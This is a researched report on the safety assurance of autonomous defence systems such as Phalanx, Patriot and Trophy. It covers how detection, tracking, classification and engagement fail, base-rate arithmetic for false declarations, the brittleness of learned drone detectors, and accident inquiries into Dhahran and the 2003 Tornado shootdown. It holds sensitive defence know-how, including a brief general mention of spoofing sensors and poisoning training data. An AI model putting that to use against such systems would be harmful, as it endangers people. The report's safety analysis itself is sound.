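# Autonomous defence platforms for rapid response and the safety assurance they need before fielding

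## What these platforms are and how little time they have

Autonomous defence platforms are weapons that protect a ship, a vehicle, a base or a city against incoming missiles, shells and drones. Software carries out some or all of the steps between detecting an object and firing at it. US Navy ships have carried these weapons since 1980. They exist because some attacks arrive faster than a crew can discuss how to respond. The same speed makes the weapons hard to supervise, because a person who cannot follow each engagement as it happens cannot reliably catch a mistake in it. Most of the confidence that the weapon will not hit airliners, friendly aircraft or bystanders therefore has to come from work that engineers and testers do before it enters service.

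### The families of platform

Automatic ship guns have the longest record of these platforms. Phalanx, a 20 mm rotary cannon that shares one mount with its own radars, first went to sea for evaluation in 1973 and fell short on performance and reliability. A later model passed its operational tests in 1977, and the carrier USS Coral Sea received the first full installation in 1980. The search radar opens a track on each object it detects, which is a running record of the object's position, speed and presumed identity. The computer discards objects that are moving away or whose speed is outside set limits, and works out whether the rest could still turn and hit the ship. If an object passes these tests, the mount turns towards it and a radar with a narrower beam takes over at about 8 km. At about 2 km the gun either fires by itself or recommends firing to the operator, depending on how the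 crew has set it. A missile at 300 m/s travels from 8 km to 2 km in 20 seconds and covers the last 2 km in under seven. The gun has been able to detect, track and choose targets and decide when to fire automatically for more than forty years, and the original design did so using written rules, with nothing learned from data.

The land version began in May 2004, when the US Army asked for a way to stop the rockets and mortar bombs landing on its bases in Iraq. A Phalanx on a trailer passed a proof-of-concept test that November and reached Iraq in 2005. The gun's automatic functions carried over almost unchanged, but its surroundings were more crowded. A warship can often keep the air and water around it clear, while a base near Baghdad has friendly helicopters overhead and houses under the line of fire. The land gun therefore fires explosive shells that destroy themselves in the air, so that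 those that miss do not fall intact on the houses.

Missile batteries reach much further. Patriot, in US Army service since the 1980s, detects, classifies and ranks aircraft and missiles automatically. It has one mode in which the crew must release each shot and another in which the battery launches unless the crew stops it. The Aegis system on American cruisers and destroyers, at sea since 1983, has a comparable automatic setting. Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, adds a calculation of where each rocket will land, so that the battery can save its interceptors for the rockets that threaten something. Interceptors are worth saving. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $6.1 billion for 1,429 of the Army's newest Patriot missiles, which works out at about $4.3 million each. (The Department of War is the US Department of Defense, which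 adopted the older name as a secondary title in September 2025.)

Active protection systems do the same job for a single vehicle at very short distances. The Soviet Union put an early one, Drozd, on tanks in the 1980s. Israel has had Trophy on its Merkava tanks since about 2010, and the US Army later bought it for the Abrams. Small radars detect an approaching rocket or anti-tank missile, software calculates whether it will hit, and a launcher fires a burst of fragments into its path. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 150 m away at an average speed of 300 m/s arrives in half a second, and the system responds without human input in that time. The crew decides only whether to have the system on, and judges whether their own infantry are too close when it is.

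Interceptor drones are newer and far less settled. Price drove their development, above all in Ukraine. In Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, spoke of "$100,000 drones destroying multi-million dollar radars". A $4 million missile is an expensive way to stop a drone at that price. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the United States still has to figure out how to use Ukrainian-style drone-on-drone fighting. The degree of automation varies by model. In some, a pilot steers by video until software takes over for the last part of the chase. Others home in on a target that a ground radar has passed to them.

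Uncrewed escorts accompany a crewed aircraft or ship and carry sensors or weapons for it. The best known are the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones meant to fly beside fighters, which first flew in 2025. The Congressional Research Service puts the fiscal 2027 budget request for them at $2.58 billion. So far, mainly the flying is automatic, and Air Force officials have said that a person will authorise the use of weapons. The drones have no service record yet, so almost all knowledge of how automatic defences behave in use comes from the guns and the missile batteries.

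### Who selects the target

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), there is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon. The most commonly used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. They classify weapons by what the operator does, not by how sophisticated the software is.

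An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon designed to let the operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon has malfunctioned. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Military writers often describe these systems as having a human "out of", "on" and "in" the loop, respectively.

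Under the directive, a gun that fires by itself is an autonomous weapon even if a sailor is watching it, ready to switch it off. A "specific group" means something like one particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a type of target. An operator who clears a battery to shoot at any drone of a certain model has therefore not selected a target in the required sense, and is operating an autonomous weapon.

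A homing missile is semi-autonomous if it pursues an aircraft the pilot selected, even though nobody steers it after launch. Phalanx changes class with its mode, although its barrel, radar and software stay the same. It is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon when it fires by itself and semi-autonomous when it only recommends firing. Patriot changes class in the same way. Trophy is harder to classify because its crew can switch it off, but nobody can interrupt an engagement that lasts half a second. It is at least arguable whether the off switch counts as the ability to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The classes also matter legally, because the Department of Defense exempts some supervised local defences from its senior-level review.

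The semi-autonomous category is less clearly defined. The Department of Defense allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to find targets, rank them, cue them to the operator and time the shot, provided the operator keeps control over selecting targets. An operator who presses a button each time a recommendation appears meets that condition on paper. Whether the operator has really selected a target depends on how long they had to examine it, and no definition can guarantee them enough time.

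### An invented base, and the vocabulary of assurance

An operator-supervised battery of interceptors defends a hypothetical air base. The figures here are illustrative. The battery's radar opens about 27 tracks a day, or 10,000 a year, of which ten a year are hostile drones. The rest are airliners, the base's own aircraft, crop-sprayers, hobby drones and flocks of birds. The battery should therefore shoot down one object in every 1,000 and must leave the other 999 alone. Over its 20-year service life, it will encounter 200,000 tracks, 200 of them hostile.

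The battery can fail by not stopping a real threat, which is a missed engagement, or by using force against people or objects that the commanders or operators did not mean to target, which is an unintended engagement. Many unintended engagements would begin with a false declaration, in which the software labels a harmless or friendly track as hostile, but this error hurts nobody if something stops the shot.

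Reliability means doing the intended task for the stated time under the stated conditions, while safety means freedom from unacceptable harm. A weapon can easily have one without the other, though people often confuse them. A battery that launches without fault at every track labelled hostile is reliable, but it can kill the wrong people if that label is on an air ambulance. Keeping its launchers locked all year would protect airliners but make the battery useless against drones. The Department of Defense rules out that way of achieving safety. Its directive defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, not as "never engaging targets".

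The department also defines "failure" broadly, to include human error, confusing displays, jamming, decoys and cyber-attack as well as broken parts and coding errors. Airliner designers contend mostly with weather and wear, but a weapon normally also faces an enemy who studies it in order to defeat it. A reliability figure from a test range without such an enemy is therefore hard to apply to a war.

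A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as an air-defence battery being armed while a friendly aircraft is labelled hostile. This is a hazard even if the battery never fires. Safety engineers work with hazards because accidents are too rare to learn much from, whereas dangerous conditions can be listed in advance and a safeguard added for each.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specified system does what its users need in real conditions. Suppose the specification for the base requires the software to label as hostile any unidentified aircraft that flies low and slow towards the runway. Testers simulate a thousand such aircraft, and the software passes verification by labelling them all hostile. Then a light aircraft with a dead radio lines up for an emergency landing, and the software labels it hostile too. More verification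 would not have found this fault, because the software meets its specification and the specification is wrong.

Every such result holds only within an operating envelope, meaning the place, weather, traffic, threats and modes for which the makers claim the system is safe and effective. Trials against two targets over a desert in clear weather do not show that a system is safe or effective against ten drones in sleet beside a town. Directive 3000.09 requires verification, validation and tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, but its glossary does not define verification, validation, reliability or hazard. This report uses those terms in their usual safety engineering senses.

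### Sixty seconds

A hostile drone flies at the example base at 50 m/s, and the radar detects it 3 km out. It will arrive in 3,000 / 50 = 60 seconds. The software needs 10 seconds to classify it and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to fly to it, so 30 seconds remain for someone to decide. In general:

decision time = (detection distance / speed) − classification time − interceptor flight time

If all ten of the year's drones arrive together, the same 30 seconds must cover ten decisions, or 3 seconds each. A missile travelling at 300 m/s that the radar detects at 9 km arrives in 9,000 / 300 = 30 seconds, and classification and the interceptor's flight take all of that time.

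| Attack on the example base | Time to arrival | Left for deciding | Per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone, 50 m/s, detected at 3 km | 60 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Ten drones together, same speed and distance | 60 s | 30 s | 3 s |
| One missile, 300 m/s, detected at 9 km | 30 s | 0 s | 0 s |

These figures are generous. The 3 seconds per drone depend on software that classifies all ten drones at once and a battery that can have ten interceptors in the air together. A person classifying the drones one after another, at 10 seconds each, would need 100 seconds, but the drones arrive in 60. The figures also leave no time for a second shot. Reserving 20 seconds for another interceptor in case the first one misses would leave the operator 10 seconds to decide about a single drone, or one second each for ten, without allowing any time to notice the miss. The calculation also allows the last interception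 to happen right over the base, where the wreckage would fall.

Detecting a threat farther away gives more warning. For the missile to leave the same 30 seconds as the single drone, the radar would have to detect it at 300 m/s × 60 s = 18,000 m, twice as far out. This is not always possible, because a low-flying missile can stay behind hills or below the horizon until it is close. Faster classification gains a few seconds but would probably produce more wrong labels.

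Commanders choose the mode of autonomy hours or days ahead, when they set the conditions for automatic fire, and that choice determines which error they risk when the operator falls behind. In a semi-autonomous mode, nobody shoots at a drone unless the operator gets to it in time, so overload produces missed engagements. In an operator-supervised mode, the battery fires unless someone objects, and an overloaded operator lets false declarations through as unintended engagements. Commanders can choose sensibly between these risks only if somebody has already measured how often the software mislabels what it detects.

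### The scale of current plans

The United States now proposes to buy uncrewed and autonomous systems in quantities that would make such measurements urgent. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is at the centre of this plan. It absorbed Replicator, a 2023 initiative to field thousands of cheap drones. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the fiscal 2027 request was $53.6 billion, while Trimble, in *Debrief*, an Aviation Week briefing, puts it at $54.6 billion. DefenseScoop, citing budget documents, reported a rise of more than 24,000%, which fits the larger sum; $53.6 billion would be a rise of about 23,600%. Either figure is well over 200 times the previous year's funding. The request covers procurement, maintenance and training for uncrewed systems of every kind, including attack drones, and not just those for base defence. The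 group would have up to five years to spend the money.

This money is also not yet in hand. Most of it depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority, separately from the annual defence bills (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the whole defence request at $1.1 trillion in ordinary discretionary funds plus $350 billion in "mandatory" funds, the kind that would go through reconciliation. The Department of War assigns $102.5 billion of the mandatory funds to next-generation technology and autonomy. In the summer of 2026, Congress had passed neither of the year's two main defence bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee is sceptical of this way of funding defence. It writes in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress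 on drones, counter-drone technology and air defence, among other things, will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone".

The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer alongside the 11 existing combatant commands. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the 30 November timetable, which sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for giving President Trump a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operational capability. Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has included permission for a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command" in its defence bill. If Congress does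 not act, the memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

The milestones Vincent lists cover guidance to the forces, career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of commander, but not testing. Directive 3000.09, the policy that governs testing, dates from January 2023. At a Senate hearing on the 2027 request, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, complained that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Military Times reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He said he expected it to change more often from now on.

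## How an engagement runs, and where each step can fail

The example base has 60 seconds to complete seven steps against a single drone. The battery detects an object, tracks it, works out what kind of object it is, identifies whose it is, decides whether to engage, fires, and then either calls off the shot or checks whether it worked. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) groups these steps into three blocks: detect, control and engage. According to Task & Purpose, the US military's drone-defence handbook has four steps, ending with a report up the chain of command. However the sequence is divided, each step mostly treats the previous step's output as fact. For example, a launcher receives the same kind of coordinates for an air ambulance as for a drone.

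| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failure | What the next step receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar echoes, heat or camera images | Contacts: points where something may be | A small drone disappears against buildings, or rain passes for an object | Nothing, or a contact with no object behind it |
| Tracking | Contacts from successive sweeps | A track with position, speed and heading | Two objects merge into one track, or one object becomes two | A position or history that belongs to no real object |
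| Classification | The track, plus shape, heat or rotor signature | A type of object, with a score | A light aircraft comes out as a drone, or a drone as a bird | The wrong type, often with a high score |
| Identification of friends | Transponder replies, flight plans, air corridors | Friend, neutral, unknown or hostile | A friendly aircraft does not reply | A friendly track with an unknown or hostile label |
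| Decision to engage | Label, track, commanders' rules, time left | An order to fire or hold | The rule fits the label but not the situation, or time runs out | A valid order against the wrong object, or no order |
| Firing | The order and a predicted meeting point | An interceptor in flight | The interceptor misses or homes on something else | A live threat with less time left, or a second object in danger |
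| Abort or damage assessment | Sensor data during and after the flight | A cancelled shot, or a report of "destroyed" or "still flying" | The abort comes too late, or a surviving drone passes for wreckage | A threat that nobody engages again, or a wasted second shot |

### From an echo to a track

Radars pick up rain, birds, waves and hillsides as well as aircraft. A receiver set to report fainter echoes will find a small drone sooner but also report more of everything else. The usual remedy is to wait for repeated contacts, because a real object reappears roughly where its speed should have taken it and most stray echoes do not. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) describes how engineers handled this in the self-defence system of US aircraft carriers. Many surveillance systems open a track after four contacts in seven sweeps land inside a suitable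 window. A three-in-five rule is quicker but less selective. If a stray echo lands in the window on 5% of sweeps, the four-in-seven rule produces a false track about once in 5,200 tries and the three-in-five rule about once in 860.

The stricter rule takes longer. On a radar that turns once every four seconds, the fourth contact arrives at least 12 seconds after the first, and a missile at 300 m/s flies 3.6 km in that time. The carriers' engineers shortened this delay by using closing speed, which a radar can measure from the change in frequency of an object's echo. Two stray echoes seldom show the same closing speed, so two matching contacts are enough to open a track. One contact is enough if the object is near and approaching very fast.

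That still left too many false tracks for a weapon that fires by itself. The requirement was "many, many years" between false engagements, and Thomas and colleagues write that the tracking system could not meet it alone. The engagement software therefore keeps a quality score for each track and withholds automatic fire until the score is high enough. How much a new contact adds depends on the chance that it landed in the window by coincidence:

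chance of coincidence = 1 − (1 − A/G)^N

Here A is the size of the window, G is the size of the region around the ship, and N is the number of contacts in that region per sweep. If the window takes up one ten-thousandth of the region, the chance that at least one contact falls in it by coincidence is 1% with 100 contacts and 9.5% with 1,000. A missile approaching over an empty sea will therefore qualify for automatic fire sooner than the same missile off a crowded coast.

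When objects fly close together, the software has to work out which contact belongs to which track, and a light aircraft that crosses the path of a hostile drone can end up with the drone's label. Smoothing, which averages noisy measurements to estimate where an object is going, adds another error. Heavy smoothing gives the steady long-range prediction that the battery needs to choose a meeting point, but it lags when the object turns. Light smoothing follows the turn but jitters. Bath reports that most combat systems use different amounts of smoothing for different jobs.

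### What it is, and whose it is

Classification often starts from weak evidence. Small drones reflect radar much as birds do, according to experiments cited in *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026). A drone's rotors help to distinguish it from a bird because the blades move towards and away from the radar many times a second, which adds a pattern of extra frequencies, called micro-Doppler, to the echo. This pattern is fainter at long range, so classification is least certain while the drone is still far away and there is the most time to respond.

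Knowing an aircraft's type is not enough to tell whose it is. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio question, which is called identification friend or foe. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is only weak evidence of an enemy, because the transponder may have failed, the crew may have loaded the wrong code, a hill may block the signal, or the aircraft may be a civilian one without the military equipment. The US services have dealt with this problem for decades. In November 2001 the Pentagon's requirements council called for stronger procedures for Mode 4, the coded signal then in use. The resulting manual, the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), covers situations that could hinder Mode 4.

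When the transponder evidence is missing, the system labels a track using doctrine, the air defenders' term for rules that commanders load in advance. The rules set out what the system must establish about the track's route, height and speed, and whether it is inside a published corridor, before labelling it hostile. Gathering this evidence takes radar time that the battery also needs for its other tracks and, in a raid, for detecting new ones.

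### Deciding, firing and stopping

To decide whether to engage, the software checks the track's label and movement against doctrine, predicts where an interceptor could meet the object, and chooses a weapon based on stocks and likely effect. This step does not correct a wrong label. The light aircraft with the dead radio matches the rule exactly, so the software issues an order that follows the rule but is based on false information.

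After launch, the main failure is a miss. Bath gives a simplified formula for the chance of destroying every member of a raid, where p is the chance that one layer of defence destroys one target, L the number of layers and N the number of targets:

chance of stopping the whole raid = [1 − (1 − p)^L]^N

If a single layer has a 90% chance of stopping each drone, it stops all ten drones in an attack only 35% of the time. Adding a second layer with the same success rate raises that to 90%, but only if the two layers fail independently. If the first interceptor missed because its seeker loses small drones against warm ground, a second interceptor of the same model will probably miss too, and the chance of stopping all ten stays much closer to 35%. Bath recommends different technologies in different layers for this reason.

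An operator can abort an interceptor after launch only if it can still receive orders. Some interceptors steer by commands or target updates from the ground throughout their flight, while others home in on the target by themselves and may have no link for receiving an abort order. At the example base, the interceptor flies for 20 seconds, so an operator who spots the mistake after launch has less time than that to abort.

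Damage assessment is the last step, and errors in it are easy to overlook. Falling wreckage also reflects radar, so a battery may report it as a live drone and waste an interceptor. The battery may also report a damaged drone as destroyed while it is still flying, leaving it free to reach the base. Layered defences save ammunition only when the battery can tell with confidence whether the first shot succeeded.

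### Why half the declarations are false

Suppose the software at the example base recognises 99% of hostile tracks and mislabels 0.1% of the others as hostile. The year's ten hostile drones produce 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 correct declarations. The other 9,990 tracks produce 9,990 × 0.001, or about 10, false ones. About half of all declarations are therefore wrong, although the software classifies 99.9% of tracks correctly.

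The cause is the rarity of the threat. Harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 999 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them yields as many declarations as the real attacks do. In general, if a fraction h of tracks is hostile, the software recognises a fraction r of those, and it mislabels a fraction m of the rest:

share of declarations that are correct = hr / (hr + (1 − h)m)

For nine in ten of its declarations to be correct at the base, the software could mislabel only about one harmless track in 9,000. Software that mislabels one in 1,000 would miss that target but look excellent in a war. If 1,000 of the year's 10,000 tracks were hostile, it would make 990 correct declarations and nine false ones. In a trial where half the tracks are hostile, only about one declaration in 1,000 would be wrong. That figure would be accurate for the trial, but it would mislead the commander of a quiet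 base.

Engineers can change the threshold, the score above which the software labels a track hostile. Lowering it reduces missed attacks but makes the software mislabel more non-hostile tracks. The middle row of this table shows the case above, and the other two rows show invented settings of the same software. Totals are for the 20-year service life.

| Threshold | Hostile tracks recognised | Other tracks mislabelled | Hostile tracks not recognised, 20 years | False declarations, 20 years | Declarations that are wrong |
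|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.01% | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| Middle | 99% | 0.1% | 2 | 200 | 50% |
| Low | 99.9% | 1% | 0.2 | 2,000 | 91% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds ten false declarations for each additional drone recognised. Lowering it from middle to low adds about 1,000 for each additional drone. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how many false declarations lead to shots, and on what a drone does if it gets through. Only better evidence reduces both false declarations and missed drones, for example from a second sensor of a different kind or a longer look at the object.

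In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) measured a similar trade-off between missed drones and false detections in real thermal camera footage. They trained several versions of YOLO, a widely used family of image detectors, on the same recordings. The largest version of one model missed 53.7% of drones, and 3.0% of its detections were false. A smaller version missed 41.9%, but 36.7% of its detections were false. The comparison is between two networks at the same threshold, so it does not isolate the effect of changing the threshold, though the researchers interpret it as the same trade-off.

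The arithmetic for the base also treats errors as random, though they usually are not. Ten false declarations a year could involve ten different aircraft, or one crop-sprayer that the software mislabels every time it works the field by the runway. A repeated error like this is easier to find and fix, but it is more dangerous until someone fixes it, because checking the same aircraft again with the same software gives the same wrong answer.

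### Where learned recognition breaks down

Much drone recognition now relies on learned components. Engineers can read a written rule and work out which objects it will get wrong, but they can't do this with a trained network. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "unknown performance in untested scenarios" among the difficulties of testing. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical failure as brittleness: performance drops quickly outside the conditions of the training data, sometimes because of changes that would seem irrelevant to a person. The paper adds that repeated tuning can make this worse. A team that keeps adjusting a weapon until it does well in temperate Europe may degrade its performance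 in the tropics, even if the training data included the tropics.

The thermal-camera study shows how large the drop can be. Lenhard and colleagues trained the large detector on CST Anti-UAV, a collection of about 238,000 frames from varied terrain and weather. They then tested it on unseen clips from that collection and on two other collections. Hamburg2 was filmed at a harbour and a university campus with two different cameras, and LRDDv3 was filmed from another drone in flight.

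| Test footage | Drones missed | Detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| CST, all backgrounds | 53.7% | 3.0% |
| CST, over water | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| CST, against sky | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| CST, against buildings | 64.3% | 11.1% |
| Hamburg2, FLIR camera | 60.3% | 2.8% |
| Hamburg2, InfraTec camera | 93.4% | 10.3% |
| LRDDv3 | 99.9% | 97.6% |

In the two Hamburg2 rows, the cameras filmed the same sites and flights from different viewpoints, but the detector's miss rate was about 33 percentage points higher in one set than in the other. A base that replaced its camera with a newer model could lose much of its ability to detect drones, even if its software stayed the same. The miss rate also rose from 37.7% to 65.3% when a drone was about as warm as its background. The detector missed 70.5% of drones that covered less than an 8-by-8-pixel area, compared with 34.3% of those between 16 by 16 and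 32 by 32 pixels. Detectors in *SimD3* (2026), a project that builds synthetic training images of drones and birds, also failed on drones that filled very few pixels. Drones look smaller at a distance, so these misses reduce the operator's warning time.

Some of the LRDDv3 collapse may come from differences between the collections rather than from the detector. LRDDv3 images are in false colour, while the others are greyscale, and its annotators drew looser boxes around the drones. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) makes the general point that comparisons across datasets mix changes in appearance with differences in labelling. But loose boxes can hardly explain a miss rate of 99.9%, because the detector scored close to zero even when a 25% overlap counted as a match.

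The miss rate of about half does not carry over to a fielded battery, because these research detectors judged single frames, whereas a battery combines many frames and usually has radar as well. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a drone in 25 consecutive frames, one second of video, would be under one in five million. But they are not independent, because a drone in front of a warm wall stays there for many frames. Lenhard and colleagues also found that the detector consistently took aircraft for drones, an error that averaging over frames cannot remove. The 3.0% figure for false detections comes from footage with about one drone per frame, unlike the sky over the example base. If the test clips match that average, the detector produced a false box roughly every 70 frames, or every three seconds.

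New types of drone are a further difficulty, because a classifier cannot train on drones that do not exist yet. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, tested whether a classifier could group unfamiliar drones correctly by their rotor signatures. They scored the grouping on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Developers often supplement scarce training data with artificial examples, but adding examples from a standard generator cut the score from 0.97 to 0.01. Adding examples from a generator constrained by the physics of rotors kept it at 0.97. In a separate test with two types of drone held back from training, the score was 0.07 with the standard generator and 0.92 with the constrained one.

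A high score does not protect against any of this. Many classifiers divide 100% among the types they were trained to recognise, so an unfamiliar type still gets one of those labels, sometimes with a score of 95%. Even a score that matches real frequencies in a trial can mislead where hostile tracks are rarer. Suppose that 90% of the tracks with a score of 0.9 were hostile in a trial with equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks. At the example base, where one track in 1,000 is hostile, a track with the same score has about a 0.9% chance of being hostile. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors perform under changed conditions, treats unstable confidence as a potentially more serious fault than a small loss of average accuracy, and recommends that researchers report how well scores match real frequencies.

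An adversary can also alter what the sensors receive so that a hostile object resembles a harmless one, or so that harmless objects look hostile and the battery wastes interceptors or hits the wrong thing. Tampering with the training data can build in either error before the weapon leaves the factory. The 99% recognition rate doesn't predict performance against such an opponent, because it is an average over test tracks, and an attacker who learns which drones make up the other 1% can send only those.

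### Failures between systems

Most defences share tracks over a network, which extends their coverage but adds errors that no single sensor has. Bath lists among these errors different time delays, biases, dropped data, and units that follow different rules for numbering and identifying tracks. A report that is four seconds old puts a 50 m/s drone 200 m from its true position and a 250 m/s jet 1 km away. If the receiving system treats the report as current, it may attach it to the wrong aircraft or open a second track where there is no aircraft.

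Small misalignments between radars can make one aircraft appear as two. If two radars disagree by half a degree, they will plot a helicopter 20 km away at points about 175 m apart, and the software may treat these as separate aircraft. The transponder reply then attaches to only one track, leaving the other as an unidentified aircraft flying low near the base. The friendly helicopter is now also a candidate for engagement, even though both radars are working within their tolerances. The US services therefore judge a shared air picture by its "clarity", meaning no spurious or ambiguous tracks, and its "commonality", meaning that every unit holds the same number, position and identity for each object.

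Now suppose a second battery joins the one at the example base, each has five interceptors ready, and ten drones arrive. If the batteries coordinate, they send one interceptor at each drone. If each picks five drones at random without knowing the other's choice, on average 2.5 drones get two interceptors and 2.5 get none. If both follow the same sensible rule and engage the nearest drones first, they pick the same five and leave the other five unopposed. Testing each battery alone would not reveal these problems, because each would get a perfect score.

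Other interactions appear only when the systems run together. One battery's interceptor appears on its neighbour's radar as a fast object without a transponder. A jammer that cuts a hostile drone's radio link may also cut the link to a friendly interceptor. One battery can label a track hostile, a second can adopt the label from the network, and the first can then receive it back as apparent confirmation. The operator sees two systems agree on the basis of a single observation.

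## Accidents in service and the limits of human supervision

In April 2003, two Patriot batteries and their headquarters mistook the same US Navy jet for an Iraqi missile. Each took the others' reports as confirmation, and the jet was shot down, killing the pilot. Official inquiries into several such accidents are the best public evidence of how automatic defences fail in service. People were in charge of every weapon involved, so the inquiries also help show how much safety a human supervisor adds.

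### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire. The General Accounting Office, in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), blamed an error in how the battery's computer handled time.

When the radar detected something that moved like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would appear next and examined only a small region around that point, called the "range gate". The prediction depended on the object's speed and on the time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second. The computer converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer's 24-bit registers stored a value slightly too small. The calculated time therefore fell short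 by about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second counted.

After 100 hours, the clock had ticked 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the error had grown to 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.34 seconds. A Scud travelling at 2,000 m/s covers 687 m in that time.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 20% |
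| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | about 250% |

The auditors' figures for the range gate's shift imply a Scud speed of 2,000 m/s. Elsewhere they give the speed as about 3,750 mph, or 1,680 m/s, which would make the final shift about 575 m. At either speed, the shift was far too large, because Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by 50%. The battery at Dhahran had passed that point about 80 hours earlier.

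Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* also describes an error that grew in proportion to the time on the clock. The computer needed the interval between two radar detections, so a slow clock need not have mattered, because nearly equal errors in the two times would almost cancel when one was subtracted from the other. The usual explanation is that programmers had corrected the time conversion in some parts of the code but not others, so the computer subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

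Engineers designed Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 mph, and they expected its batteries to move every few hours. Against such an aircraft, eight hours of running would have shifted the gate by about 18 m, so tests under those conditions were unlikely to expose the fault. In the Gulf, the Army used the same computer against targets more than twice as fast and left it running for days.

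On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, Israeli crews who had recorded data from their own Patriots told the Army's project office about the 20% shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long, and they did not work out when the error would become disabling. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, but the crew at Dhahran had no reason to know this was necessary. The corrected software reached them on 26 February, the day after the attack.

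An operator with a veto could not have prevented the failure of the battery at Dhahran, because a veto only stops a wrong shot and there was no proposed shot to stop.

### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The British board of inquiry found many contributory factors, which the Ministry of Defence published in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

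The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, which seemed to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigators also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures.

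The software did what its specification required. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many models available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. This was a failure of validation, like the rule at the example base that catches a light aircraft with a dead radio.

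Several safeguards outside the software had also failed. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had found it working before the engines started, but the board had no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight. The battery could have checked a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

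The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have made the system reclassify it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory review of how the Army dealt with human factors in Patriot, puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The difference matters for judging the crew, because they could have waited if they had a minute, although they were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but in ten seconds they could do little more than accept or reject the system's classification.

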